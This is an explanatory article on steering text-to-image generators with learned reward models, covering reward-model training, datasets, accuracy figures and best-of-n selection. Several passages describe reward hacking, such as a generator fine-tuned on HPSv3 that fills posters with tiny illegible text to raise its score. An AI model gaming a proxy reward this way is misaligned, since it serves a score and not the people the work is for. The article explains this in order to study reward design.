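# Steering text-to-image generators with learned reward models: best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning and cultural rewards

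## Image generators, reward scores and the two ways to use them

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Imagen, is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train the generator on a huge, loosely sorted collection of captioned images. It then produces pictures like those in the collection, whether or not they are good. People want an image that looks right, shows what they asked for and gets right even the details they didn't think to mention, but nobody can write those wishes down as a formula.

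A reward model is a second network that scores images in place of a formula. It is usually trained on human judgments, and it takes a prompt and an image and returns one number. A developer can use this score to pick the best of several generated images, or to train the generator further so that its images score higher.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both start from the fact that spoiling an image with noise is easy, and that a network can learn to reverse the damage. The recipe is shortest for flow matching, which *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) uses as the common form for both. Take a training image, draw a field of random numbers of the same size, and blend the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

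noisy image = (1 − t) × clean image + t × noise

velocity = noise − clean image

The network takes the noisy image, t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity. Training reduces its squared error over many images and values of t.

Suppose a pixel is 0.8 in the clean image and the noise there is −0.4. At t = 0.5 the blend is 0.2, and the velocity is −1.2. Moving t back from 0.5 to 0.25 changes the pixel by −0.25 × −1.2 = 0.3, which brings it to 0.5, the blend for t = 0.25. Continuing to t = 0 at the same velocity returns the pixel to 0.8.

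At generation time there is no original clean image, and many clean images could match the same noisy one. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network's velocity therefore points towards the average of all the images that match. A single long step from pure noise would produce that average, which is a blur. The sampler instead takes a short step, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats. Fewer images match after each step, so the average becomes sharper. This process is called denoising, and it commonly takes 40 or 50 steps.

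An image's broad layout settles early in a run and its detail settles late. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored the network's guess at the finished picture throughout a 40-step run, using one prompt and several starting noises. Every guess scored badly up to step 15, and the scores separated the good runs from the poor ones only from about step 30.

The process usually runs on a compressed code for the image, and a decoder turns the final code into pixels. Samplers also differ in whether they add fresh noise during generation. In practice, diffusion and flow models can each use either kind of sampler, although *Generative Models* (2026) distinguishes them by whether they sample randomly (diffusion) or follow a fixed path (flow).

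An autoregressive generator works more like a language model. It produces an image as a sequence of small coded pieces, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the earlier pieces. Its images vary because of these random draws rather than starting noise, but a reward model can score them in the same way.

### One prompt, many images

A random-number generator produces the starting noise from a single integer, the seed. A different seed gives different starting noise, which leads to a different picture. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the same seed and prompt always produce the same picture, so *FlowOpt* (2025) treats the whole run as one function of the noise and the prompt.

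Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, measured how much the seed matters by asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a stated number of objects against various backgrounds. Seed 50 gave the right number in 14 of 16 images, and seed 23 in only 3. They chose that pair for illustration, and the spread was smaller in a larger test with 480 images per seed, where five seeds ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% correct, as counted by a vision-language model. Images from the same seed tend to have objects in the same regions, and only some of these arrangements leave room for four apples.

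*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) is a broader study, using about 46 million images from 1,024 seeds and two generators. A classifier could identify the seed from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures or pictures with borders, whatever the prompt. Seeds that scored well with one set of prompts on HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, also tended to score well with another set. Swapping seeds partway through a run had no visible effect, and the paper concludes that the starting noise matters far more than any later noise. That test is weak, because the sampler it used adds no later noise in its usual setting.

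A developer who runs one prompt many times can choose among the results, but for prompts about particular cultures the images can be very similar. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) wrote 983 prompts about everyday life in ten countries and had people from those countries judge the resulting images. They also ran every prompt through the FLUX.1-dev generator with four seeds and measured how many distinct images came out, counting near-duplicates as less than one each. The average was 1.5 out of four. For 20 prompts where annotators had already found a cultural mistake, the researchers inspected four images each, and in every case at least three of the four repeated the mistake. Choosing prompts that had already produced a mistake biases this result somewhat, but not enough to explain that much repetition.

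### What the number measures

A reward is a function r(prompt, image), and it need not come from human judgments. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used image file size as one of their rewards and trained generators whose pictures compressed unusually well or unusually badly. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, call the same kind of function a verifier because they use it only to pick among candidates.

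*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) gives an example of scores from a reward model built for cultural fit. The prompt asks for friends enjoying feijoada, a black-bean stew, at a Brazilian home. The model scored one generated image 1.38 and another 0.87. A human annotator criticized the second for showing a brownish liquid with what looked like green peas, in a room that did not look Brazilian. Only the difference between the two scores is meaningful, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. This is because the model was trained on pairs of images made for the same prompt (a method called Bradley-Terry training), from which it learned which image should score higher and by how much.

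People's real judgment and the learned score are different things, and the whole subject turns on the difference. McAllister and colleagues speak of a "true reward", which covers vague aims such as beauty or good composition and which no one can optimise directly, and of proxy rewards, which anyone can. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the gap as a subtraction:

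proxy gap = true reward − learned reward

No one can measure the first term, so this is a way of thinking more than a quantity to compute. A gap of the same size for every image would be harmless. The gap does harm when it varies from image to image, so that the score ranks a worse picture above a better one. For instance, a reward model might give higher scores to images with warm light and smiling faces, but barely lower the score when the wrong dish is on the table.

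### One family meal, two uses of the score

One prompt in CulturalFrames is "Families sharing dumplings during Chinese New Year celebration". Families and dumplings are explicit expectations because the prompt names them, but other expectations are implicit. Chang and Chen give the example of chopsticks, which many people would expect at a traditional Chinese meal without asking for them. For the dumpling prompt, the generator missed an explicit expectation. Annotators objected that the food was baozi, which are filled steamed buns, and Nayak and colleagues found the same fault in all four images they looked at for the prompt.

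Selection is the simpler use of a reward. The developer draws n starting noises, generates an image from each, scores the images against the prompt and keeps the top one. This doesn't change the generator's weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. With the four images just described, selection would return the best-looking plate of buns. A larger n helps only if the generator sometimes produces dumplings. If one image in twenty showed them, a batch of 4 would contain at least one dumpling image about 19% of the time, and a batch of 64 about 96% of the time. The reward model would still have to give a dumpling image the highest score in the batch for selection to return it.

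Best-of-n selection takes extra computing time at every request. Generating 64 images at 40 steps each requires 2,560 runs of the network, and only one image is kept. Xu and colleagues give this computing time as their reason for going on to train the generator itself. Selection does have a safety advantage, because the developer can quickly replace or remove a bad reward model without leaving any trace of it in the generator.

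In fine-tuning, the developer runs the generator on many prompts, perhaps including this one, scores the images, and adjusts the network's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. McAllister and colleagues describe this geometrically, as bending the flow so that more of the possible starting noises end in regions of high reward. A seed that used to produce buns may now produce dumplings. Black and colleagues show how the image changes over the course of training, using rows of pictures generated from the same prompt and seed.

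Fine-tuning does most of its computation before anyone uses the generator, and afterwards one image can be enough. Xu and colleagues tried both uses with the same reward model, picking the best of 64 images from an unchanged generator and, separately, taking a single image from a fine-tuned one. When Black and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on at most 398 prompts, the change carried over to prompts outside that set. This helps when the reward is right, but any error in the reward carries over too.

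Fine-tuning doesn't automatically solve the bun problem either. Many methods learn by comparing the generator's own images with each other. If every image for the prompt shows buns, the scores differ because of something else, such as the lighting, and training will change that instead. Some methods follow the slope of the reward model directly and can in principle push the generator towards a dish that no sample contained, provided the slope points towards dumplings.

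### How far the generator has moved

The usual measure of how much fine-tuning has changed a generator is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probability distribution of the fine-tuned generator's images with that of the reference model, which is the generator before fine-tuning. For each image, the calculation takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the fine-tuned generator is to produce it than the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the images the fine-tuned generator produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two generators are identical.

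Say the reference model shows dumplings in 20% of its images for the prompt and buns in the other 80%, and ignore every other difference. If fine-tuning turns this into 80% dumplings and 20% buns, the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83 nats

A milder shift, to 40% dumplings, gives about 0.10 nats, and a generator that shows only dumplings gives about 1.61. The measure does not depend on quality, so a shift from 20% to 80% plates of plastic fruit would also give 0.83.

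No one can list every possible image, so *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes the divergence between the generator being trained and the reference model one denoising step at a time. It calculates each step's divergence from the difference between the velocities that the two generators give for the same noisy image. It then subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward to penalise departures from the reference model. This penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the images get no better or get worse. Best-of-n selection also shifts the mix of images that people see, but n limits the size of the shift.

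### A short history

The idea came from language models. Developers were already training a reward model on human comparisons, then raising the language model's score with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model by trial and reward. Xu and colleagues released ImageReward in April 2023 and presented it as the first general-purpose preference reward for text-to-image generation. They trained it on about 137,000 comparisons between images. PickScore and HPSv2 followed the same approach that year.

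Reinforcement learning was harder to carry over from language models. The usual methods depend on the probability of the whole output, which a language model gives for its reply, but there is no practical way to compute it for a diffusion model's finished image. One early method, from Lee and colleagues in 2023, avoided this problem by giving high-scoring images more weight in ordinary training. In May 2023, Black and colleagues applied reinforcement learning more directly by treating each denoising step as a separate decision and giving the reward after the last step. The probability of each step is easy to compute when the sampler adds random noise. A method called DPOK did much the same at about the same time.

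Flow matching then replaced the older diffusion models. Its sampler follows a fixed path from each seed, so reinforcement learning could vary only the seed. In May 2025 Liu and colleagues added randomness to the sampler and combined it with GRPO, a method from language models that judges each image against others made from the same prompt. This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%. The reward was a rule-based check with an object detector, so the result shows how well the training works with a reliable score but is little evidence of how well it works with a learned one. DanceGRPO applied the same idea to flow models, and in March 2026 McAllister and colleagues called reinforcement learning a standard step in finishing an image generator.

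Methods that search at generation time developed in parallel. Ma and colleagues set out a general framework for this search in January 2025, with best-of-n selection as the simplest case. Work such as *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) continues this line of research.

Work on cultural fit is more recent. In June 2025, CulturalFrames reported that annotators gave images less than full marks for matching the prompt and its cultural setting 44% of the time, and that existing automatic scores agreed poorly with those annotators. Chang and Chen used that data to build their reward model in July 2026, focusing on implicit expectations. On image pairs that excluded close calls, the model matched people's rankings 83.49% of the time, compared with 67.96% for PickScore. They suggest using it to train generators but did not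 do so.

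## How an image reward model is trained and tested

Researchers built ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 in much the same way. They gathered prompts, generated several images for each and asked people which image they preferred. They then trained a network so that its scores ranked the images roughly as people had. The people and their instructions do more than the network to determine what a high score means, though papers tend to focus on the network.

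### From a choice to a loss

Training needs a formula that turns two scores into a prediction of which image a person will choose. Most image reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

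loss = −ln σ(score of preferred image − score of rejected image)

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred image scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each pair's effect on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected image, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

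Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer image A to image B. The average loss over their choices is lowest when A scores 1 higher than B. If 95 prefer A, the best gap is about 3. The gap therefore reflects how many people agree, not how strongly they feel. Now suppose B shows the wrong dish, and one annotator in four knows this and picks A while the others choose at random. Then 62.5% prefer A, and the best gap is only 0.5. If B's flaw were instead a crooked table that everybody noticed, the best gap would be much larger.

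A single ranking supplies many pairs. The annotators for ImageReward ranked four to nine images per prompt, and nine images without ties yield 36 pairs. Some papers, including those on PickScore and HPSv2, write the loss as a KL divergence between the person's choice and the predicted probabilities, which gives the same loss when there is a clear winner. PickScore's training also uses ties, counting each as half a vote for each image, so the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

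The formula treats every label as equally reliable, although some were given carelessly or were close calls. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains its network to predict a range for each score instead of a single value. A wide range moves the predicted probability towards 50%, which makes the model less confident about hard cases. With the same network and data, this raised accuracy on four test sets by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points.

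Bradley-Terry scores also place all images on one scale, so they cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, tried giving each image several numbers instead. With two numbers per image, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the score gap becomes a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ or its negative, depending on the sign convention, and can represent such a cycle. They found this more accurate, but they offer an ordinary Bradley-Terry version for uses that need a single score per image, such as best-of-n selection.

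### Whose choices, and under what instructions

Xu and colleagues took the prompts and images for ImageReward from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion and the images it produced. They hired annotators through a professional company, after testing whether each candidate agreed with the researchers. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 7 for alignment with the prompt, for fidelity and overall, ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, and then ranked the images for each prompt. The resulting comparisons cover 8,878 prompts. Each prompt had one annotator, and an inspector checked the work.

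The written instructions put fidelity and harmlessness above alignment in most cases. Fidelity meant that things should look as they really are. Examples of failure were a Spider-Man with too many legs, a unicorn with several horns and people eating noodles with their hands, so the instructions treated a breach of table manners like an error in anatomy. The annotators also had Chinese machine translations of the prompts, many of which contained names from Western culture. Annotators who didn't recognize a name were advised to search for pictures of it. If the name didn't seem to affect the score, they could instead leave it unresolved and judge the image as a whole, but then they could not have checked that part of the prompt.

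The people who chose between images for PickScore received hardly any instructions. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected the choices through a web application that they advertised on social media. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. The users knew what they had wanted from their prompts, which a hired annotator cannot know, but the researchers knew little about the users. Some prompts are also overrepresented. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, counted that 34.9% of the examples use prompts that occur more than 50 times each. Kirstain and colleagues reduce the effect by giving each example of a frequent prompt less weight.

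PickScore learns one average taste from all these users, although every choice in the data has an anonymous user ID. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these IDs to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 most active users, and tests each reward on 50 held-out choices by that user.

For HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2, 50 contractors ranked images and 7 others checked the rankings. Wu and colleagues took prompts from DiffusionDB and from captions of ordinary photographs. They used ChatGPT to remove style words from the DiffusionDB prompts, because 28.5% of them mention "artstation", a website for artists, and 15.0% name the same painter. The dataset contains 798,090 choices among 433,760 images, which come from nine generators and a set of real photographs. One person ranked each group of images in the training set, and ten people ranked each group in the test set.

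Under the annotation instructions for HPDv2, a sharper, more attractive image should beat a distorted or blurry one even if that one fits the prompt better. In one example, where the prompt is a cat with two horns, the guide ranks a well-drawn cat with elf ears above a badly distorted alternative. Annotators were to rely on the prompt mainly when two images looked about equally good.

For the prompt about families sharing dumplings at Chinese New Year, one image might show an attractive plate of buns and another a blurry plate of dumplings. An annotator following the HPDv2 guide would prefer the buns, and one following the ImageReward guide probably would too. In Pick-a-Pic, the person who asked for dumplings chooses. Reward models trained on these three sets of labels could therefore rank the images differently even if each model learned its labels correctly.

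Ma and colleagues wanted cleaner labels for HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. Their annotators had to match at least 16 of 20 reference choices based on the judgments of professional artists. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and only pairs with very high agreement went into training. A batch from the image service Midjourney is the exception, and its labels are the users' own picks. Filtering by agreement removes careless labels, but it also removes every pair on which people honestly differ. The researchers also added 57,759 real photographs as examples of top quality. They chose the photographs that an existing aesthetic reward model scored in the top tenth of each category, so the new model's scores partly reflect the older model's.

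### From embeddings to scores

The oldest design, CLIPScore, uses no preference data. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP was trained on captioned web images so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. CLIPScore measures how closely the embeddings of a prompt and a generated image match in direction. This takes little compute, but Zhou and colleagues point out that CLIP tends to ignore word order, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" can get nearly the same score.

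The LAION aesthetic predictor, which the makers of Stable Diffusion used to filter their training data, is a small network that takes CLIP's image embedding as input. It learned from people's ratings of single pictures instead of choices between two. It never receives the prompt, so it can't judge whether a picture shows what the user asked for.

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's structure and retrain part or all of it on people's choices. Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. The text and image halves still work separately, and the program compares only their finished embeddings. In the version behind HPSv2, the text half takes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the image half takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a generated image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to that size leaves about one pixel in 21, which probably makes thin objects such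 as chopsticks harder to judge.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that HPSv2 learned people's preferences mostly by changing how it processes images rather than prompts. The full model got 83.27% of test pairs right. Accuracy barely fell, to 82.89%, when they retrained only the image half, but it fell to 78.37% when they retrained only the text half.

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a related model whose text network can use parts of the image while it processes the words. A small extra network turns the combined result into a score. Trained on the same preference data, BLIP reached 65.14% accuracy and CLIP reached 62.98%. ImageReward overfitted quickly, and Xu and colleagues got the best result by freezing 70% of the layers.

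Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation*, report that these CLIP and BLIP rewards give unduly low scores to richly detailed, attractive images. A likely reason is that similarity to the prompt drops when the image contains a lot that the prompt does not mention. If so, the rewards would also tend to mark down images for including details that people expect but do not ask for. The paper's alternative measures how much of the text the image contains and adds a second score based only on the image.

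### Rewards built on multimodal language models

VQAScore computes a text-image alignment score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a multimodal language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. This probability is available before the model generates any text. The method has no natural way to use a label such as "people slightly preferred the left one". Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that all methods based on the probability of a chosen word learn from fixed answers and perform poorly on pairs that differ only slightly.

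HPSv3 and Zhou et al.'s LLaVA-Reward score images without asking the model a question. They run the prompt and image through a multimodal language model and pass its final internal state to a small extra network, the reward head, which outputs one number. Bradley-Terry training then works as before. LLaVA-Reward keeps most of a 4.2-billion-parameter model fixed and trains separate small add-ons for alignment, visual faults, safety and overall preference. Its reward head also takes in information from the image through what the paper calls skip-connection cross-attention. HPSv3 retrains all of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 48 processors.

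Model size mattered more than model type when Ma and colleagues trained three networks on the same data. On HPDv3, CLIP got 63.5% right, a multimodal language model with 2 billion parameters got 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version got 76.9%. On the other three test sets, the 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than CLIP.

The remaining approach is to have the model write its judgment as text. UnifiedReward, from 2025, writes out its score. In *PosterReward*, a 2026 paper on judging posters, a model first writes an analysis of the image, and a separate module then gives the score. The analysis lets a developer see why an image scored badly, but it requires a second run of a large model for every image. UnifiedReward was poor at picking the best of eight posters because it often gave several of them the same score, probably because a written score can take only a limited number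 of values.

A multimodal language model can also compare several images at once and pick the best. PosterReward showed Gemini 2.5 Pro eight posters made from the same prompt and asked for the number of the best one. If the first poster was good enough, the model tended to choose it, and its written reasoning mostly justified that choice. The paper doesn't report how often this position bias occurred, but it is a serious fault in a selector because, on some prompts, best-of-eight would return the image the user would have got without any selection.

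When a model compares two images, one remedy for order bias is to ask it twice, with the order swapped, and trust the answer only if it stays the same. *PosterReward* did this with three models to label its training data, which gave six judgments per pair. Four people then checked a sample of 1,000 pairs. Where all six judgments agreed, at least three of the four people agreed with them 87.2% of the time, and at least three disagreed 4.6% of the time. The paper used a looser filter, which allowed one dissenting or tied judgment, because it kept 70,000 pairs instead of 20,000. The labels in this larger set were right 78.6% of the time.

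Swapping the image order doesn't scale well to larger groups. Comparing every pair among eight images in both orders takes 56 calls, while a model that scores each image alone needs eight and has no position bias.

Some fine-tuning methods need the reward's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would change the score. Only some of the designs provide it. The sizes in the table below come from Zhou and colleagues, except those in the last two rows.

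| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Parameters | Gradient to the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Prompt and image, processed separately | Similarity | 0.4 billion | Yes |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image only | Predicted rating | 0.3 billion | Yes |
| PickScore | Prompt and image, processed separately | Similarity retrained on choices | 1 billion | Yes |
| ImageReward | Prompt and image, processed together | Score | 0.5 billion | Yes |
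| VQAScore | Image and a question containing the prompt | Probability of "yes" | 11 billion | Yes, but needs a lot of memory |
| LLaVA-Reward | Prompt and image | Score | 4 or 8 billion | Yes, but needs a lot of memory |
| HPSv3 | Prompt and image | Score | 7 billion | Yes, but needs a lot of memory |
| UnifiedReward | Prompt and image | Score written as text | 7 billion in one version | Not through the written text |

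A reward without a usable gradient can still be used to select images and to train a generator by reinforcement learning, which needs only the score.

### What pairwise accuracy measures

The standard test measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the image that people preferred in a pair. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ma and colleagues report the percentages below for six scorers on the test sets of four datasets.

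| Scorer | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 65.1 | 48.6 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

The aesthetic predictor gets 76.8% on HPDv2 without using the prompts. That is better than ImageReward and close to the 78.1% rate at which two of the dataset's annotators agree. On Pick-a-Pic, where people judged images for their own prompts, it does no better than chance, which is 56.8% because the scoring gives half a point when either the person's choice or the model's prediction is a tie and the other is not. A model can therefore score well on HPDv2 without using the prompt, as one might expect when the annotation instructions put looks first.

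HPSv3 scores highest on every test set in this table, though only narrowly on the ImageReward set. It was trained on 1.5 million pairs, more than HPDv3 contains, so some of its training data came from elsewhere and may have been similar to the older test sets.

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be. Annotators for ImageReward agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs, so a model with 65.1% accuracy predicts one annotator's choices about as well as another annotator would. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts. But the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the users wanted. The test also had only 500 examples, so each figure has a statistical error of about two percentage points. The results suggest that PickScore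 predicts a user's choice about as well as a stranger does.

Accuracy depends heavily on how different the two images are in quality. Each HPDv2 pair compares images from two generators, and some generators are much worse than others. HPSv2 is right on 98.8% of pairs between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, an older and weaker system, and people agree with each other 93.1% of the time on these pairs. Between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4, its accuracy drops to 72.0% and human agreement to 65.2%. The overall accuracy of 83.3% averages easy and hard pairs, so a different mix of generators would have given a different number.

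This matters for steering because both best-of-n selection and fine-tuning compare images that one generator made from one prompt. HPDv2 contains no such pairs. The ImageReward test set is closer to that situation because all its images come from Stable Diffusion, and no scorer in the table exceeds 67% on it. The same caution applies to Chang and Chen's cultural reward model, whose test excluded close comparisons.

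A model's ranking can also depend on how ties are counted. MJ-Bench, which tests alignment, safety and visual faults separately, reports accuracy with and without ties, the pairs on which a model shows no clear preference. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, an updated HPSv2 has the highest alignment accuracy when ties are left out, at 70.1%. With ties included, it falls to 47.3%, behind PickScore at 58.8% and VQAScore at 63.2%. The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Reward scores 67.5% either way.

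A general preference reward can be a poor measure of overall quality, as the safety part of MJ-Bench shows. PickScore, ImageReward and the updated HPSv2 score the unsafe image higher more often than the safe one, with accuracies of around 40% when ties are excluded. LLaVA-Reward gets above 90%, using an add-on trained on safety labels.

### Does accuracy predict usefulness for steering?

Pairwise accuracy may not show how well a reward model will steer a generator, because it counts mistakes without measuring whether they share a pattern. Two reward models could each be right 70% of the time, with one making mistakes at random and the other making them because it always favours warm light. A generator in training can't learn much from random mistakes, which don't consistently reward any one feature, but it can learn to add warm light to everything. Selection and training also favour the images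 with the highest scores, and average accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of how well the model judges those images.

In these experiments, a reward model's pairwise accuracy only partly predicted how well it picked the best image from a batch. Xu and colleagues had people mark the best of eight images for each of 371 prompts, then checked how often each reward model scored that image highest. Random picks would match 12.5% of the time. ImageReward matched on 39.6% of prompts, PickScore on 38.3%, and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, on 39.9%. Their pairwise accuracies on the same paper's main test were 65.1%, 62.8% and 60.8%, so a four-point spread in accuracy made no measurable difference to the top choice. However, when people judged images that the three models had picked from batches of 64, their order of preference matched the order of accuracy.

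Larger gaps in accuracy have a clearer effect on image selection. Kirstain and colleagues generated many images per prompt, partly by adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the text, and used different scorers to select one. People preferred the images selected with PickScore to those selected with CLIP 71.3% of the time and to those selected with the aesthetic predictor 85.1% of the time, which matches the order of the three scorers on the Pick-a-Pic test. PickScore's selections beat ordinary unselected images 71.4% of the time, less often than they beat the aesthetic predictor's, so selecting by looks alone may have given worse results than not selecting.

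*PosterReward* again provides the best available test of a specialised reward. Its benchmark has 1,740 pairs of posters, kept only where at least three of four professional annotators agreed. The benchmark has a basic part and an advanced part, which uses images from stronger generators. A reward model trained on 100,000 general preference pairs from HPDv3 reached 75.8% accuracy on the HPDv3 test, but only 57.0% on the basic posters and 34.1% on the advanced ones, where it ordered about two pairs in three the wrong way round. Adding 70,000 poster pairs to the training data raised accuracy to 85.0% on the advanced posters and slightly, to 77.1%, on HPDv3.

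The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards and asked people to compare the resulting posters. Overall, people preferred those from the generator trained with PosterReward. Training with HPSv3 improved the main headlines, but the generator also learned to fill posters with tiny illegible text, like the credits at the bottom of a film poster. A reward that only checked spelling, by running character recognition on the image, produced the most accurate lettering but worse-looking type. In this case, a reward model's usefulness for training went along with its accuracy on pairs of posters rather than on general pairs. However, the researchers were testing their own model on the kind of image they had trained it to judge.

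## Best-of-n selection and other search at generation time

Best-of-n selection needs no training. For each prompt, the developer generates an image from each of n random starting noises and keeps the one with the highest reward. This takes n runs of the generator and n runs of the reward model. The runs don't depend on each other, so with enough processors the user waits about as long as for one image, though the total computation still grows with n. Papers often count only the generator's computation, which is reasonable when the reward model is small. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) timed several scorers alongside a generator that takes 800 milliseconds per image. CLIPScore took 14 milliseconds and ImageReward took 25, but LLaVA-OneVision, a multimodal language model with 7 billion parameters, took 500,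 more than half the time needed to generate the image.

### How far selection can shift the images

Selection leaves the generator alone but changes the mix of images that people see. The KL divergence between the selected images and the generator's ordinary ones has a known limit:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. For any image the generator could make for the prompt, let u be the share of its possible images that score lower. If the image is drawn, it is selected only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could have produced it, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected images, or ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u). The selected image has the highest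 u of n random draws, for which ln u averages −1/n, and this gives the formula. It is exact if no two images tie, and ties only lower the divergence.

Suppose again that 20% of a generator's images for the Chinese New Year prompt show dumplings and the rest show buns, and that the reward depends only on which food appears. Best-of-4 raises the share of dumplings to 59%. The resulting divergence is 0.37 nats, below the limit of 0.64 because many images tie on reward.

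The ratio n × uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-64 selection can make an image at most 64 times as likely. If the generator shows dumplings once in 10,000 images, selecting from 64 images with a perfect reward model will produce dumplings in at most 0.64% of outputs. Selection cannot produce dumplings if the generator never does. Fine-tuning does not have this limit, which can help or harm the results.

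### What a higher score is worth

How much better the chosen image is depends on how closely the reward follows real quality. If both are normally distributed over the images for one prompt, with a correlation of 0.5, the image with the highest reward out of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in reward. Its expected quality is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.3 times the correlation.

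| n | Limit on KL (nats) | Gain in reward (standard deviations) | Gain in quality at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

A perfect reward model would get the same 1.2 from a batch of five, so improving the reward model can save a great deal of computation.

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Under the same assumptions, a reward with that correlation orders two random images correctly two times in three, which is close to the 67% or so that the best scorers reach on the ImageReward test set, whose images all come from Stable Diffusion. Each label in that set is one annotator's opinion, so the correlation with average opinion may be somewhat higher.

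The example is also optimistic in assuming that each extra point of reward brings the same gain in quality, however high the score already is. A reward model's mistakes are concentrated at very high scores, because an image can score that high either by being good or by having some feature that the model overrates.

Returns diminish even on the reward itself. In the table, going from 4 images to 16 adds about 0.7 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 64 adds about 0.6 for four times as many extra images. Riise and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and found that the expected top score grew with the logarithm of the number of images for ImageReward, CLIPScore and an aesthetic reward. Each doubling of the batch therefore adds roughly the same amount to the score but requires twice as many extra images as the previous doubling.

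These gains are multiples of the scores' standard deviation, so they shrink when a generator's images resemble each other. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*, found that generators trained at larger scale produce less varied images for the same prompt. This fits the CulturalFrames result for FLUX.1-dev, where four seeds gave the equivalent of 1.5 distinct images. Yu and colleagues' method generates the images for one prompt in parallel and, in the first few denoising steps, pushes parts of each image's internal representation away from the most similar parts of the others. In a test on 100 prompts, this widened the spread of scores, but pushing too hard lowered the average.

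### Selection against fine-tuning in 2023

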